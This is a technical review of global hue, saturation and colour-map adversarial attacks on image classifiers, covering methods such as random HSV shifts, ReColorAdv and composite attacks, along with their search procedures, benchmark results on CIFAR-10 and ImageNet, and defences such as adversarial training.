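# Global hue, saturation and colour-mapping functions as adversarial attacks on image classifiers

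## Colour, classifiers and one rule for the whole image

A global recolouring attack changes every colour in a picture by one rule, chosen so that an image classifier mislabels the picture while people still recognise what it shows. The rule can be as simple as turning every hue by the same amount round the colour wheel, or as elaborate as a lookup table with a new colour for each old one. This research began with Hosseini and Poovendran's *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), which shifted hue and saturation at random. Laidlaw and Feizi's *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) described the general case and introduced a far more flexible attack, ReColorAdv. Most of the attacks date from 2018 to 2023 and were tested on networks from those years. The tests often use two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck,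 and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

### Images, classifiers and adversarial examples

A computer stores a photograph as a list of pixels, each described by three numbers for the strength of its red, green and blue light. On a scale from 0 to 1, black is (0, 0, 0), white is (1, 1, 1), and the paint of a red car might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.

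An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses Z(x) for the raw scores, or logits, that the network computes for image x. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the highest number becomes the label. This is always the class with the largest logit, because softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

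An adversarial example is a changed image that people label as before but the classifier labels differently. Hosseini and Poovendran define the attacker's problem as finding an image x* with Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x), where F is the classifier and Ω is human vision. A program can check the second condition immediately. Nobody has a formula for Ω, so every attack replaces the first condition with one a computer can calculate, which may be a poor substitute.

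Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) add two requirements in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on human raters. The classifier must have labelled the original correctly, since otherwise an attacker could leave the image unchanged and count the classifier's existing error as a success. People must also find the changed image about as free of tampering as the original. A photograph of a purple lawn can easily pass the labelling test but fail this second requirement. In *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) similarly distinguish most attacks, which are meant to produce images that nobody could tell from the original, from colour attacks, which are often meant only to produce images that arouse no suspicion when the viewer has no original to compare them with.

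Most recolouring attacks are untargeted, meaning they succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label.

### Separate changes and a single rule

The usual way to make an adversarial example is the additive attack, which gives every pixel its own small change:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ)

The attacker chooses each δ separately and keeps it within a limit. A common limit on the largest change to any single number (the L∞ distance) is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. The limit has to be small because thousands of unrelated changes look like noise, and enough noise makes a picture unreadable.

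Global recolouring replaces the separate changes with one function:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Laidlaw and Feizi call any attack of this form functional, whether it acts on images, sound or text. In a colour attack, f is the colour map. The same f applies to every pixel in a photograph, but the attacker normally searches for a new f for each photograph.

Two pixels on the door of the red car are both (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). An additive attack within the 8/255 limit can change one to (0.83, 0.07, 0.1) and the other to (0.77, 0.13, 0.1), leaving the door faintly speckled. A colour map f gives both pixels the same output, so if f(0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), both turn the same blue. Two of the three channels change by 0.7, more than twenty times the additive limit, but the door is still one even colour.

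Outlines survive for the same reason. An outline is where neighbouring pixels differ, so the boundary between the red door and the grey road stays in place as long as f maps the red and the grey to different colours. Areas of flat colour gain no new edges. Shading is a gradual run of similar colours, and it stays gradual if f changes similar colours in similar ways.

A single rule for the whole image can still destroy the picture. The constant map, for example, turns every colour into the same one. Laidlaw and Feizi rejected one possible limit on f partly because it allowed constant maps. A rule can also be too flexible. Few pixels in a photograph match exactly, and if every pixel had its own colour, an unrestricted f could move each of them independently. The functional attack would then be an additive attack with a looser limit. A hue shift avoids this because two numbers cannot describe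 such an irregular map. A flexible colour map needs a smoothness penalty in the attack's objective to discourage it from moving similar colours in different ways.

The rule does not depend on a pixel's position, so a colour map cannot change a red car without also changing a brick of the same red behind it. Attacks such as ColorFool fall outside the strict definition because they first locate people, sky, plants and water and restrict the colour changes there. Papers often compare these attacks with global recolouring anyway.

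Each kind of attack can produce images that the other cannot. Suppose an additive attack may change each pixel of a grey image by up to 0.03, and a functional attack may darken or lighten the whole image by up to 10%. Darkening by 10% takes a pixel from 0.8 to 0.72, which is a bigger change than the additive attack allows. The functional attack cannot change one pixel and leave the rest alone. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that applying both in turn yields images that neither attack can produce alone, provided the original has at least one pixel that is bright enough (above 0.3 with these limits). A classifier that resists small additive changes may therefore still be fooled by recolouring.

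### Three ways to write a colour

Cameras, screens and most classifiers represent colour in RGB, as amounts of red, green and blue. Dimming a coloured surface changes all three numbers, so brightness has no coordinate of its own. RGB distance is also a poor measure of how different two colours look to a person. Two pairs of colours can be equally far apart in RGB, yet one pair can look much more different than the other.

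HSV describes the same colours by hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, running from red at 0 through yellow, green, blue and magenta back to red at 1. Saturation is colourfulness, with 0 for grey. Value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. The car's red has hue 0, saturation 0.875 and value 0.8; moving its hue by a third of the wheel gives the green (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Hosseini and Poovendran treat value as carrying an object's structure and hold it fixed while they shift hue and saturation. Value is only a rough measure of perceived brightness. Pure yellow (1, 1, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 1) both have value 1, but yellow looks much lighter, so a hue shift can also change apparent lightness. Hue shifts don't affect greys, which have no hue.

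CIELUV has one coordinate for lightness, L, and two for chroma, U and V (this V is unrelated to the value in HSV). It was designed so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches the difference people perceive. A limit of a given size therefore allows about the same visible change to a red as to a green, which is not true in RGB. In the U–V plane, hue corresponds to the direction from grey and colourfulness to the distance from it. CIELUV distance does not depend on what object has the colour, so a shift that goes unnoticed on a wall may make a face look ill. An attack that works in HSV or CIELUV converts the image, applies f, and converts the result back to RGB for the classifier.

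### Searching for a harmful rule

Choosing a rule means choosing the numbers that define it. Random search draws these numbers at random, recolours the image and runs the classifier, and repeats until the classifier gives a wrong label. Grid search tries evenly spaced values in order. It suits rules with very few numbers, because at ten values per number, a rule with two numbers needs 100 trials and a rule with twelve needs a trillion.

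Projected gradient descent uses slopes in place of guesses. The attacker calculates how the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is, would respond to a tiny change in each parameter of f. Each parameter then moves a small step in the harmful direction, and any parameter that has left its permitted range goes back to the nearest end of it. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, write the step for a single parameter δ as

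δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(slope of the loss at δ))

where α is the step size and clip enforces the range. For a hue shift the slope is one number, so each step turns the hue of the whole picture by α in one direction or the other. The permitted range is a parameter bound: it limits the numbers behind the rule, and only indirectly the distance that any pixel travels. The calculation runs backwards through the classifier to the pixel colours, and from there through the colour map to its parameters, so the colour map itself needs usable slopes. HSV is awkward in this respect, because the slope of the conversion from RGB jumps abruptly between neighbouring colours.

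When an attack has very few parameters, gradient search can work worse than random guessing. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers by rotating and translating images, which takes three parameters. Their standard CIFAR-10 network labelled 92.6% of unmodified test images correctly. Accuracy was 62.7% after 200 gradient steps per image, no better for the attacker than a single random rotation and translation (60.9%). Taking the worst of ten random tries lowered it to 20.1%, and a full grid search to 2.8%. The loss had many minor peaks where the gradient method got stuck. A hue shift may be easier to search than these geometric changes. Still, when a gradient attack with one or two colour parameters does little damage, a weak search is as plausible an explanation as a robust model.

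Many colour attacks measure their progress by the logit margin, the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If a photograph of a cat scores 5.1 for cat and 3.8 for dog, with everything else lower, the margin is 1.3. If recolouring brings the scores to 4.0 and 4.2, the margin is −0.2 and the label is now dog. The margin loss, or Carlini–Wagner loss, is

max(Z(x′)_y − max_{i≠y} Z(x′)_i, −κ)

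where x′ is the recoloured image and y the true class. An attacker lowers this quantity, so the steps go downhill. With κ = 0 the loss stops falling as soon as the label is wrong, and a larger κ pushes for a more confident error. The cut-off is useful when the attack has a second aim, such as a smooth colour map or a small overall change. As the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains for additive attacks, once the margin term reaches zero the optimiser works on the other term alone. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions for targeted additive attacks and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on.

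Gradient methods need a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the network's weights. In a black-box setting the attacker can at most submit images and see the network's outputs, which is enough for random or grid search. The attacker can also try transfer, which means building the adversarial image on a network they do have and using it against the target, but this often fails. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, tuned colour filters against the ImageNet network Inception-v3 and changed its label for 93% of images, but the same images succeeded only 16% of the time against ResNet-50.

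Defenders use these search methods too. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes adversarial training as two nested optimisations. The inner one searches for a harmful change to each training image, and the outer one trains the network on the changed images.

### Counting the failures

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has searched for a harmful change to each one. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images whose label the attack changes, so it depends on which images the experimenter attacks. Hsiung and colleagues report both and compute the success rate only on images that the model had labelled correctly. Under that convention, accuracy under attack equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by (1 − success rate). The 2018 random search cut a network's accuracy from 93.6%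 to 5.7%, a success rate of about 94%.

Average accuracy on random recolourings can be high even when accuracy under attack is near zero. If a classifier errs on one in every hundred possible recolourings of each image, its average accuracy is 99%, but an attacker with 1,000 independent tries per image will defeat it more than 99.99% of the time. Real classifiers' error rates vary more between images, but the two measures still differ. In Hosseini and Poovendran's experiments, one random hue shift changed the label of just over 14% of images, and up to 1,000 tries left only 5.7% correct. Average accuracy is useful for judging a camera under odd lighting, but a system with an adversary should be judged on its worst case. Even the measured worst case can overstate the model's robustness, because a failed search does not prove that no harmful rule exists.

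### The families of colour map

The attacks differ most in how many numbers define f. A hue and saturation shift takes two. A separate gain for each RGB channel takes three, and adding an offset to each makes six. *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) makes each new channel a random blend of the old three. A full set of blending weights has nine numbers, or twelve with offsets. A tone curve maps old intensity to new through straight segments, with one parameter each; *ALA* (2022) applies such a curve to lightness alone. ReColorAdv stores a new colour (three numbers) at each point of a grid spanning the colour space and interpolates between the points.

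A rule with more parameters is more flexible, but the changes it makes are not necessarily more visible. Two parameters are enough to turn a red car blue, while ReColorAdv has tens of thousands and keeps each colour close to its original value. Its form can in principle express the simpler rules, and Laidlaw and Feizi list hue shifts, gains with offsets and colour inversion as special cases of a functional attack. But ReColorAdv's tight limits on colour changes rule out most of the large shifts that the simpler attacks rely on.

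| Family | What the colour map does | Free parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSV shift | Moves every hue by one amount and every saturation by another | 2 | Hosseini and Poovendran |
| Gains, offsets and channel mixing | Rescales the RGB channels, adds constants to them or blends them | 3 to 12 | *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* |
| Tone curves | Maps old intensity to new, piece by piece | Tens to hundreds (64 for one curve of 64 pieces, 192 for a separate curve per channel) | Zhao and colleagues, *Adversarial Color Enhancement* |
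| Colour grid (ReColorAdv) | Looks up a new colour on a three-dimensional grid and interpolates | 46,875 in RGB (25 × 25 × 25 points); 49,152 in CIELUV (16 × 32 × 32 points) | Laidlaw and Feizi |

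## Random shifts of hue and saturation

The simplest of these attacks turns every hue in a picture by the same angle and adds the same amount to every saturation. Hosseini and Poovendran use trial and error to find a pair of shifts that makes the classifier mislabel the picture. The attack works in a black-box setting and needs only the label the classifier gives each image. Some later papers call it SemanticAdv or SemAdv. Fazlija and colleagues, who showed its images to human raters, describe it as the first unrestricted colour-based attack, meaning that it sets no limit on how far a pixel's colour may move.

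### The search

For each image, the program does the following:

1. Convert the image from RGB to HSV, with all three coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1, and set a counter i to 0.
2. Draw a hue shift δH at random from the whole circle, 0 to 1.
3. Draw a saturation shift δS at random between −i/1000 and i/1000.
4. Give every pixel the hue (H + δH) mod 1 and the saturation clip(S + δS, 0, 1), and leave its value V alone.
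5. Convert the result to RGB and run the classifier. If the label differs from the one it gave the original, stop and keep the image.
6. Otherwise add 1 to i and go back to step 2, giving up after 1,000 trials.

Hue is circular, so shifting a hue of 0.9 by 0.3 gives 0.2. Saturation is clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so adding 0.4 to 0.75 gives 1. Hosseini and Poovendran also considered changing the hue and saturation of each pixel separately, which would satisfy the same condition on value, but this adds visible noise throughout the image.

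The interval for δS widens gradually because large saturation shifts degrade the image. A shift near −1 turns it grey, and a shift near 1 makes every colour garish. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore define the task as finding the smallest saturation shift that changes the label, with no limit on the hue shift. Widening the interval approximates this with little computation. On the first trial i is 0, so only the hue changes. If the label first changes when i is 50, the saturation shift is at most 0.05. The search doesn't then try smaller shifts, so it may miss the minimum, but it reserves large shifts for images whose labels didn't change under smaller ones. Even if the search runs all 1,000 trials, only about 150 of them shift saturation by more than 0.5, compared with about 500 if the full interval were used from the start.

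The attack does not restrict hue in this way. From the first trial, the average hue shift is a quarter of the colour wheel, and grass is as likely to become purple as a slightly different green. Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) object in *ColorFool* that the attack ignores the image's content and so gives unnatural colours to skin, sky, plants and water, where people notice them most.

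### One pixel through the attack

An orange-brown pixel with RGB (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) has a value of 0.8, the largest of the three numbers. Its saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest numbers divided by the largest, or 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Red is largest and blue smallest, so the hue lies between red (0 degrees) and yellow (60 degrees). Green is a third of the way from the smallest number to the largest, so the hue is a third of the way from red to yellow, at 20 degrees.

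Suppose the program draws δH = 0.5, half a turn. The new hue is 200 degrees, a third of the way from cyan (180) to blue (240). Blue is now the largest channel and takes the pixel's old value, 0.8. Red is the smallest, at 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2. Green falls from 0.8 at cyan to 0.2 at pure blue, so a third of the way along it is 0.6. The pixel is now (0.2, 0.6, 0.8), a clear blue.

Green has changed by 0.2, and red and blue have each changed by 0.6, which is nearly twenty times the usual limit of about 0.03 for additive perturbations. If the same trial also draws δS = −0.25, the saturation falls to 0.5 and the pixel becomes a paler blue, (0.4, 0.67, 0.8).

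### Results on CIFAR-10

Hosseini and Poovendran attacked three networks. The first was VGG16, a 16-layer design from 2014, with standard training. The second was the network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which was adversarially trained to resist small additive changes. The third was a VGG16 trained in every round on both original and randomly recoloured images, with hue shifts from the whole colour circle and saturation shifts between −1 and 1.

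| Network | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Adversarially trained against additive changes | 87.3% | 8.4% | 90% |
| VGG16 trained on recoloured images too | 89.9% | 69.1% | 23% |

(The 8.4% comes from the paper's table and its account of the experiments; the introduction gives 8.6%.)

Some of the mistakes are between similar classes. In the published version's examples, the classifier labels a recoloured truck as an automobile and a ship as an airplane. Other mistakes are stranger, and it labels an airplane as a dog and an automobile as a frog.

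The adversarially trained network tested whether the recolouring had fooled VGG16 through some noise-like pattern. If it had, a network hardened against such patterns should have resisted the attack. The network did not, so resistance to small changes made separately to each pixel gave almost no protection against one large change shared across the image. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues found something similar with their own version of the attack on another CIFAR-10 network, ResNet110. Their attack succeeded on 86.7% of images after ordinary training and on 96.6% after training with a modified loss and images from an additive attack. The same defence cut the additive attack's success rate from 96.9% to 50%.

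Training on recoloured images helped much more, but it lowered accuracy on the originals by 3.7 points. Hosseini and Poovendran caution that a network trained on random hue shifts may become robust to hue shifts and little else, and they expect it to fail against other changes that preserve an object's identity. A better search than 1,000 random guesses might also lower the 69.1%.

A targeted version of the attack succeeded 35.4% of the time on images that VGG16 had classified correctly. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for every image, so recolouring could reach about three of them on average. One image of a horse was classified as a bird, a cat and a frog under three different shifts. Adjusting only hue and saturation therefore gives an attacker a lot of control over the label, though far less than an additive attacker has by changing thousands of pixel values.

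The attack also works on networks other than VGG16. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues report that it succeeded on 86.3% of CIFAR-10 test images against ResNet50, 89.8% against ResNet18 and 99.3% against AlexNet, an older and weaker network. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each class, the rates were 88.9%, 93.1% and 99.4% respectively.

The recoloured images also fooled networks that the attacker had not used. CIFAR-10 images built against ResNet50 fooled ResNet18 43% of the time and AlexNet 70% of the time, while none of the four additive attacks in the comparison exceeded 41% on an unseen network. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to the size of the colour changes, which affect the whole picture, including the parts that matter most to a classifier. They also tried cleaning the images with coarser colour levels, median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the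 median of its neighbourhood) and JPEG compression. These filters remove fine speckle, but a hue shift adds almost none, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on every network and dataset.

### A typical shift and the worst of a thousand

The first trial, a single random turn of the colour wheel, fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of images, and the other failures came from repeated attempts. Suppose every image ran the same 14% risk on every trial. Ten trials would then fool the network on 78% of images and twenty trials on 95%, and after 1,000 there would be no survivors at all. Since 5.7% of the images did survive, the risk must vary a great deal from one image to another. An image for which just 0.3% of shifts are harmful has only about one chance in twenty of lasting 1,000 trials, so the survivors probably have very few harmful shifts, or none. (The true sums are messier,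 because the saturation interval widens as the search goes on.)

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, measured the average effect of hue shifts. They turned the hues of the CIFAR-10 test images through the full circle in steps and averaged a network's accuracy over all the steps. Their ResNet-44 scored 93.7% on the originals and 85.3% on average across the shifts, a loss of about 8 points, compared with about 88 for VGG16 under the search for the worst shift. The comparison is loose because the networks differ and Lengyel and colleagues did not change saturation. They also turned colours around the line from black to white in RGB, which is close to an HSV hue shift but does not hold value fixed. Still, 85.3% is not far from the accuracy of about 80% that the first trial of the 2018 attack would have left.

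The gap between the typical and worst effects of colour shifts persists after training with colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of the training images. Lengyel and colleagues' network, trained with jitter, scored 93.0% on the original images and averaged 92.9% across the hue shifts. But the accuracy of the VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran trained in a similar way fell by almost 21 percentage points when the attack made 1,000 random tries. Jitter seems to make harmful shifts rare without eliminating them.

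### Value and perceived lightness

Holding value fixed preserves less of an object's structure than Hosseini and Poovendran assume. Value is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue channels, regardless of which one that is, but human eyes are much more sensitive to green light than to red, and least sensitive to blue.

Relative luminance takes this into account. It runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and for standard screen colours it is

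Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

where R, G and B are amounts of light. (The numbers stored in an image file follow a curve and need converting first, but 0 and 1 stay as they are.) Half a turn of hue makes pure yellow into pure blue. Value stays at 1, but relative luminance falls from 0.93 to 0.07, about a thirteenth. On CIELUV's lightness scale, where white is 100, the colour drops from 97 to 32. Wilke, explaining HSV to people who choose colours by hand, uses the same yellow and blue to warn that a change of hue will usually make a colour quite a bit lighter or darker.

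How much a hue shift changes lightness depends on the colour. When the orange-brown pixel from the worked example turns blue, its luminance rises modestly from 0.23 to 0.28, or from about 55 to 60 in lightness. But the same shift lightens some colours in a photograph and darkens others. For example, half a turn changes a bright yellow bird against a deep blue sky into a blue bird against a yellow sky. In a black-and-white print, the light bird on a dark background would become a dark bird on a light background. A classifier that fails on this picture may be reacting to the reversed contrast as much as to the strange colours.

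An outline can also be entirely absent from the value channel. White is (1, 1, 1) and pure blue is (0, 0, 1), so both have value 1. An image of pure blue lettering on white paper therefore has a uniform value channel, and the letters appear only in the saturation channel. A saturation shift of −1 would erase them. The widening interval makes such a large shift rare, but smaller negative shifts fade the letters in proportion to the shift.

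Raising saturation causes a different problem for greys. A pure grey has no hue, so software usually sets its hue to 0, the position of red. This placeholder has no effect while saturation stays at 0, but it becomes visible once the attack adds saturation. With δH = 1/3 and δS = 0.3, the grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.35, 0.5, 0.35), a dull green. Every white wall, grey road and pale cloud in the picture takes the same green tint, and only pure black stays unchanged.

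Applying the same hue and saturation shifts to every pixel can make similar colours look different, especially when they are nearly grey. The RGB colours (0.50, 0.49, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.49, 0.50) look identical, but the first has a red hue and the second a blue one. Adding 0.3 to the saturation, without shifting the hue, turns them into (0.50, 0.34, 0.34), a dusty red, and (0.34, 0.34, 0.50), a slate blue. Coloured blotches can therefore appear on a grey surface with slight camera noise.

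### Whether the label survives

A recoloured image is a fair test only if its correct label has not changed. To argue that it has not, Hosseini and Poovendran cite the shape bias, people's tendency to name objects by their shape. If people go by shape, a cat with a new hue is still a cat, and a classifier should give it the same label. Hosseini and Poovendran add that convolutional networks, the type they attacked, are designed to process the spatial layout of an image, and that earlier research had found a shape bias in networks trained on ImageNet. They did not test human viewers and relied on their own judgement that the objects were still recognisable.

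The psychology research behind the argument is too narrow to fully support it. The paper cites a 1988 study by Landau, Smith and Jones, once for the claim that shape outweighs size and texture and once for the claim that it outweighs colour. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, two- and three-year-olds in that study extended a new name to objects of the same shape regardless of texture and size. The summary does not list colour. Later research extended the finding to colour, but all of it concerns how people name unfamiliar objects, whereas a classifier's task is to recognise familiar ones.

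Scorolli and Borghi (2015), in *Square bananas, blue horses*, come closer to that task. They showed 20 students pictures of animals and of fruit and vegetables, and asked which of these two categories each picture belonged to. Some pictures had false colours and others had distorted shapes. False colours made no difference for animals. Distorted shapes made performance worse, for fruit more than for animals. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of shape relative to colour, because other viewers had judged the distorted shapes to be further from the originals than the false colours were. Telling an animal from a fruit is also much easier than telling a cat from a dog in a picture 32 pixels wide.

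Scorolli and Borghi cite a meta-analysis of 35 experiments in which colour helped people recognise objects, especially those with a characteristic colour and mainly when people had to name them. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?* (2026), which introduces a dataset of word–colour associations, also reports that people recognise objects faster and more accurately in their usual colours, with the largest advantage for objects such as bananas. This evidence weakens the shape-bias argument but does not overturn it, because people still call a blue banana a banana, even if they take slightly longer to do so.

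The argument fails when colour is part of what defines a class. Lengyel and colleagues built an extreme case from handwritten digits in red, green and blue, with a separate class for each combination of digit and colour. Turning a red 3 blue changes the correct label, so a classifier should change its answer. A network given only grey versions of these images scored 24%, against 72% for one given the colours. Ripeness is a more everyday example, since ripe and unripe fruit may differ in little except colour.

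Flowers are a less clear case. Lengyel and colleagues point out that monkshood's purple-blue colour helps to distinguish it from snapdragon. On Flowers-102, a set of photographs in 102 flower classes, their ordinary network's accuracy fell from 66.8% on the originals to an average of 13.4% across hue shifts. A typical shift reduced accuracy far more than on CIFAR-10. But the same design trained with colour jitter scored 68.8% on the originals and 68.4% on the shifted images. Shape and texture evidently provided enough information for a network to do at least as well without relying on hue, and the first network had not learned to use that information.

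The objection is weak for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, few of which have a characteristic colour. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 in colour misclassified 7.9% of test images and one trained in greyscale misclassified 8.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Since a network can do almost as well without colour, the correct label can hardly depend on it. Networks can still fail badly on new hues, even when colour is irrelevant to the label. Yang and colleagues trained a small network on coloured handwritten digits, where only the digit determined the label. It misclassified 1.5% of digits in hues it had seen during training and 57% in new hues, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

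Hue shifts are harder to defend as label-preserving on ImageNet, because some of its thousand classes are distinguished partly by colour. Lemon and orange, for example, are separate classes, and shifting a yellow lemon's hue by about 30 degrees towards red gives it the colour of an orange. If a classifier then labels it "orange", a person glancing at the picture might make the same mistake, but the attack's success rate gives this error the same weight as labelling an airplane a dog.

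## Hue and saturation shifts optimised within fixed limits

Hsiung and colleagues used gradients to adjust hue and saturation within fixed limits. Their search takes ten steps and needs the network's weights, whereas the 2018 search made up to 1,000 guesses and needed only the classifier's label. Their composite attack has six components: four global recolourings (hue, saturation, brightness and contrast), a rotation of up to 10 degrees, and a small additive attack. They tested each component alone as well as in combination, so their results separate the effect of hue from that of saturation, which the 2018 results cannot do. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, had already used projected gradient descent to search colour parameters, in their case the twelve numbers of a rule that blends the RGB channels.

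### Four colour components and their limits

Each component has one parameter, δ, limited to a fixed interval. The last column shows how the orange-brown pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) from the earlier example changes when δ is at each end of its interval.

| Component | Rule | Interval for δ | The pixel at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | H + δ | −180° to 180° | (0.2, 0.6, 0.8) at both |
| Saturation | S × δ | 0.7 to 1.3 | (0.8, 0.52, 0.38) and (0.8, 0.28, 0.02) |
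| Brightness | Each RGB channel + δ | −0.2 to 0.2 | (0.6, 0.2, 0) and (1, 0.6, 0.4) |
| Contrast | Each RGB channel × δ | 0.7 to 1.3 | (0.56, 0.28, 0.14) and (1, 0.52, 0.26) |

Hsiung and colleagues clip saturation, brightness and contrast to the range from 0 to 1 after changing them. They multiply saturation, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran added to it. Pure grey has saturation 0, so multiplying leaves it grey, and the attack cannot tint white walls or grey roads. The contrast component is closer to an exposure control, because it scales every channel up or down from black, while photo editors usually stretch contrast around a middle grey.

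The published hue formula also clips values at 0 and 360 degrees. Read literally, it would turn a blue at 200 degrees into red when δ is 180, because the sum of 380 would be clipped to 360. On a colour wheel, 380 should wrap around to 20 degrees, an orange. The clipping may be only loose notation. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) write the same operation with wrap-around, as Hosseini and Poovendran did.

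### The search and the order of components

For each component, the attack picks a random starting δ from the interval and recolours the image. If the classifier mislabels the result, the search stops. Otherwise, the attack moves δ by one step of projected gradient descent and tries again. The commands in *Composite-Adv*, the code that Hsiung and colleagues released, allow ten steps for each colour component and twenty for the additive attack.

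The step size is 2.5 × (interval width) / (2 × number of steps). With ten steps, this is an eighth of the interval, or 45 degrees for hue, 0.075 for saturation and contrast, and 0.05 for brightness. Each step uses only the sign of the slope, so the steps do not shrink as the search nears a peak.

When the attack combines components, their order affects the result. For a channel value of 0.9, raising brightness by 0.2 clips it to 1, and a contrast factor of 0.7 then reduces it to 0.7. In the opposite order, contrast reduces it to 0.63 and brightness raises it to 0.83. Five components have 120 possible orders, and the attack can choose one at random or learn one using gradients.

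To learn an order for its components, the attack keeps a square table of weights, with a row for each place in the order and a column for each component. At each place it blends the outputs of all the components according to the weights, so the loss on the resulting image has a gradient with respect to every weight. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss, then rescales rows and columns in turn until each sums to about 1. An assignment algorithm then picks one component for each place. The attack repeats this up to five times. On ImageNet, the five components other than the additive attack reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 31.2% in random order and 20.6% in learned order.

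### What each component does alone

The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the classifier has to name a digit. "Additive" means adversarially trained against small additive changes.

| Dataset, network and training | Original images | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, normal | 76.1 | 50.9 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 71.8 |
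| ImageNet, ResNet-50, additive | 62.4 | 38.1 | 58.4 | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, normal | 95.2 | 81.8 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, additive | 87.0 | 70.8 | 84.8 | 77.0 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34, normal | 94.0 | 75.8 | 92.3 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34, normal | 95.4 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 93.7 |

On ImageNet, the hue attack lowers the normally trained network's accuracy by 25 points, more than the other three components put together. Additive training gives no protection. Among images that each network had labelled correctly, the hue attack succeeded on 34.3% after normal training and 39.9% after additive training. Additive training also seems to make networks more sensitive to overall lightness. With it, the brightness attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.3% to 11.7%, and the contrast attack's from 1.6% to 8.4%.

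Combining components lowers accuracy much more than shifting hue alone. On the normally trained ImageNet network, adding saturation to hue lowers accuracy from 50.9% to 45.8%, and adding rotation, brightness and contrast in turn lowers it to about 21%. Including the additive attack as well reduces it to zero. As a defence, Hsiung and colleagues took additively trained networks and trained them further on images attacked with all six components. The resulting ImageNet network kept 38.9% accuracy under the five components other than the additive attack, but scored only 60.0% on the original images. Against hue alone it scored 51.0%, almost the same as the normally trained network's 50.9%. On CIFAR-10, the hue results were also close, at 81.2% for the defended ResNet-50 and 81.8% for the normal one. The scores are similar because the defended networks lose far less accuracy to a hue shift but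 start from a lower one.

### How much of the damage comes from the width of the interval

Hue has a much wider interval than the other components: it can take any value, while saturation can change by at most 30%. In the worked example, the hue attack moves a channel by up to 0.6, and the other attacks by 0.18 to 0.24. The difference is larger for the most vivid colours. A half turn of hue changes pure red to cyan and moves all three channels across their full range, whereas no other component can move a channel by more than 0.3. The single-component results therefore compare the components only at these four intervals, and do not show that networks are more sensitive to hue than to an equally visible change in brightness.

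Mohapatra and colleagues measured how far hue, saturation and lightness each had to shift before a classifier failed. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average shifts found by grid search were 118 degrees for hue, and 0.40 for saturation and 0.30 for lightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these averages, only the hue shift falls within the limits that Hsiung and colleagues allow. The comparison is rough because Mohapatra and colleagues aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, which takes a larger shift than an untargeted attack, and used HSL, which defines saturation and lightness differently from HSV.

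But the width of the hue interval cannot explain the SVHN result. The interval is the same full circle, and the network has the same design as the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, yet shifting hue lowers accuracy by 2 points instead of 18, slightly less than shifting brightness does. A likely reason is that SVHN already contains many different hues, which, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), makes hue a smaller challenge there than brightness or contrast. A network that has seen red, blue and green sevens gains little by relying on any one of those colours. A wide interval lets the attacker use strange colours, but how much harm they do depends on the colours in the training images. On ImageNet, a few of the errors may also be reasonable, as with the lemon that takes on the colour of an orange.

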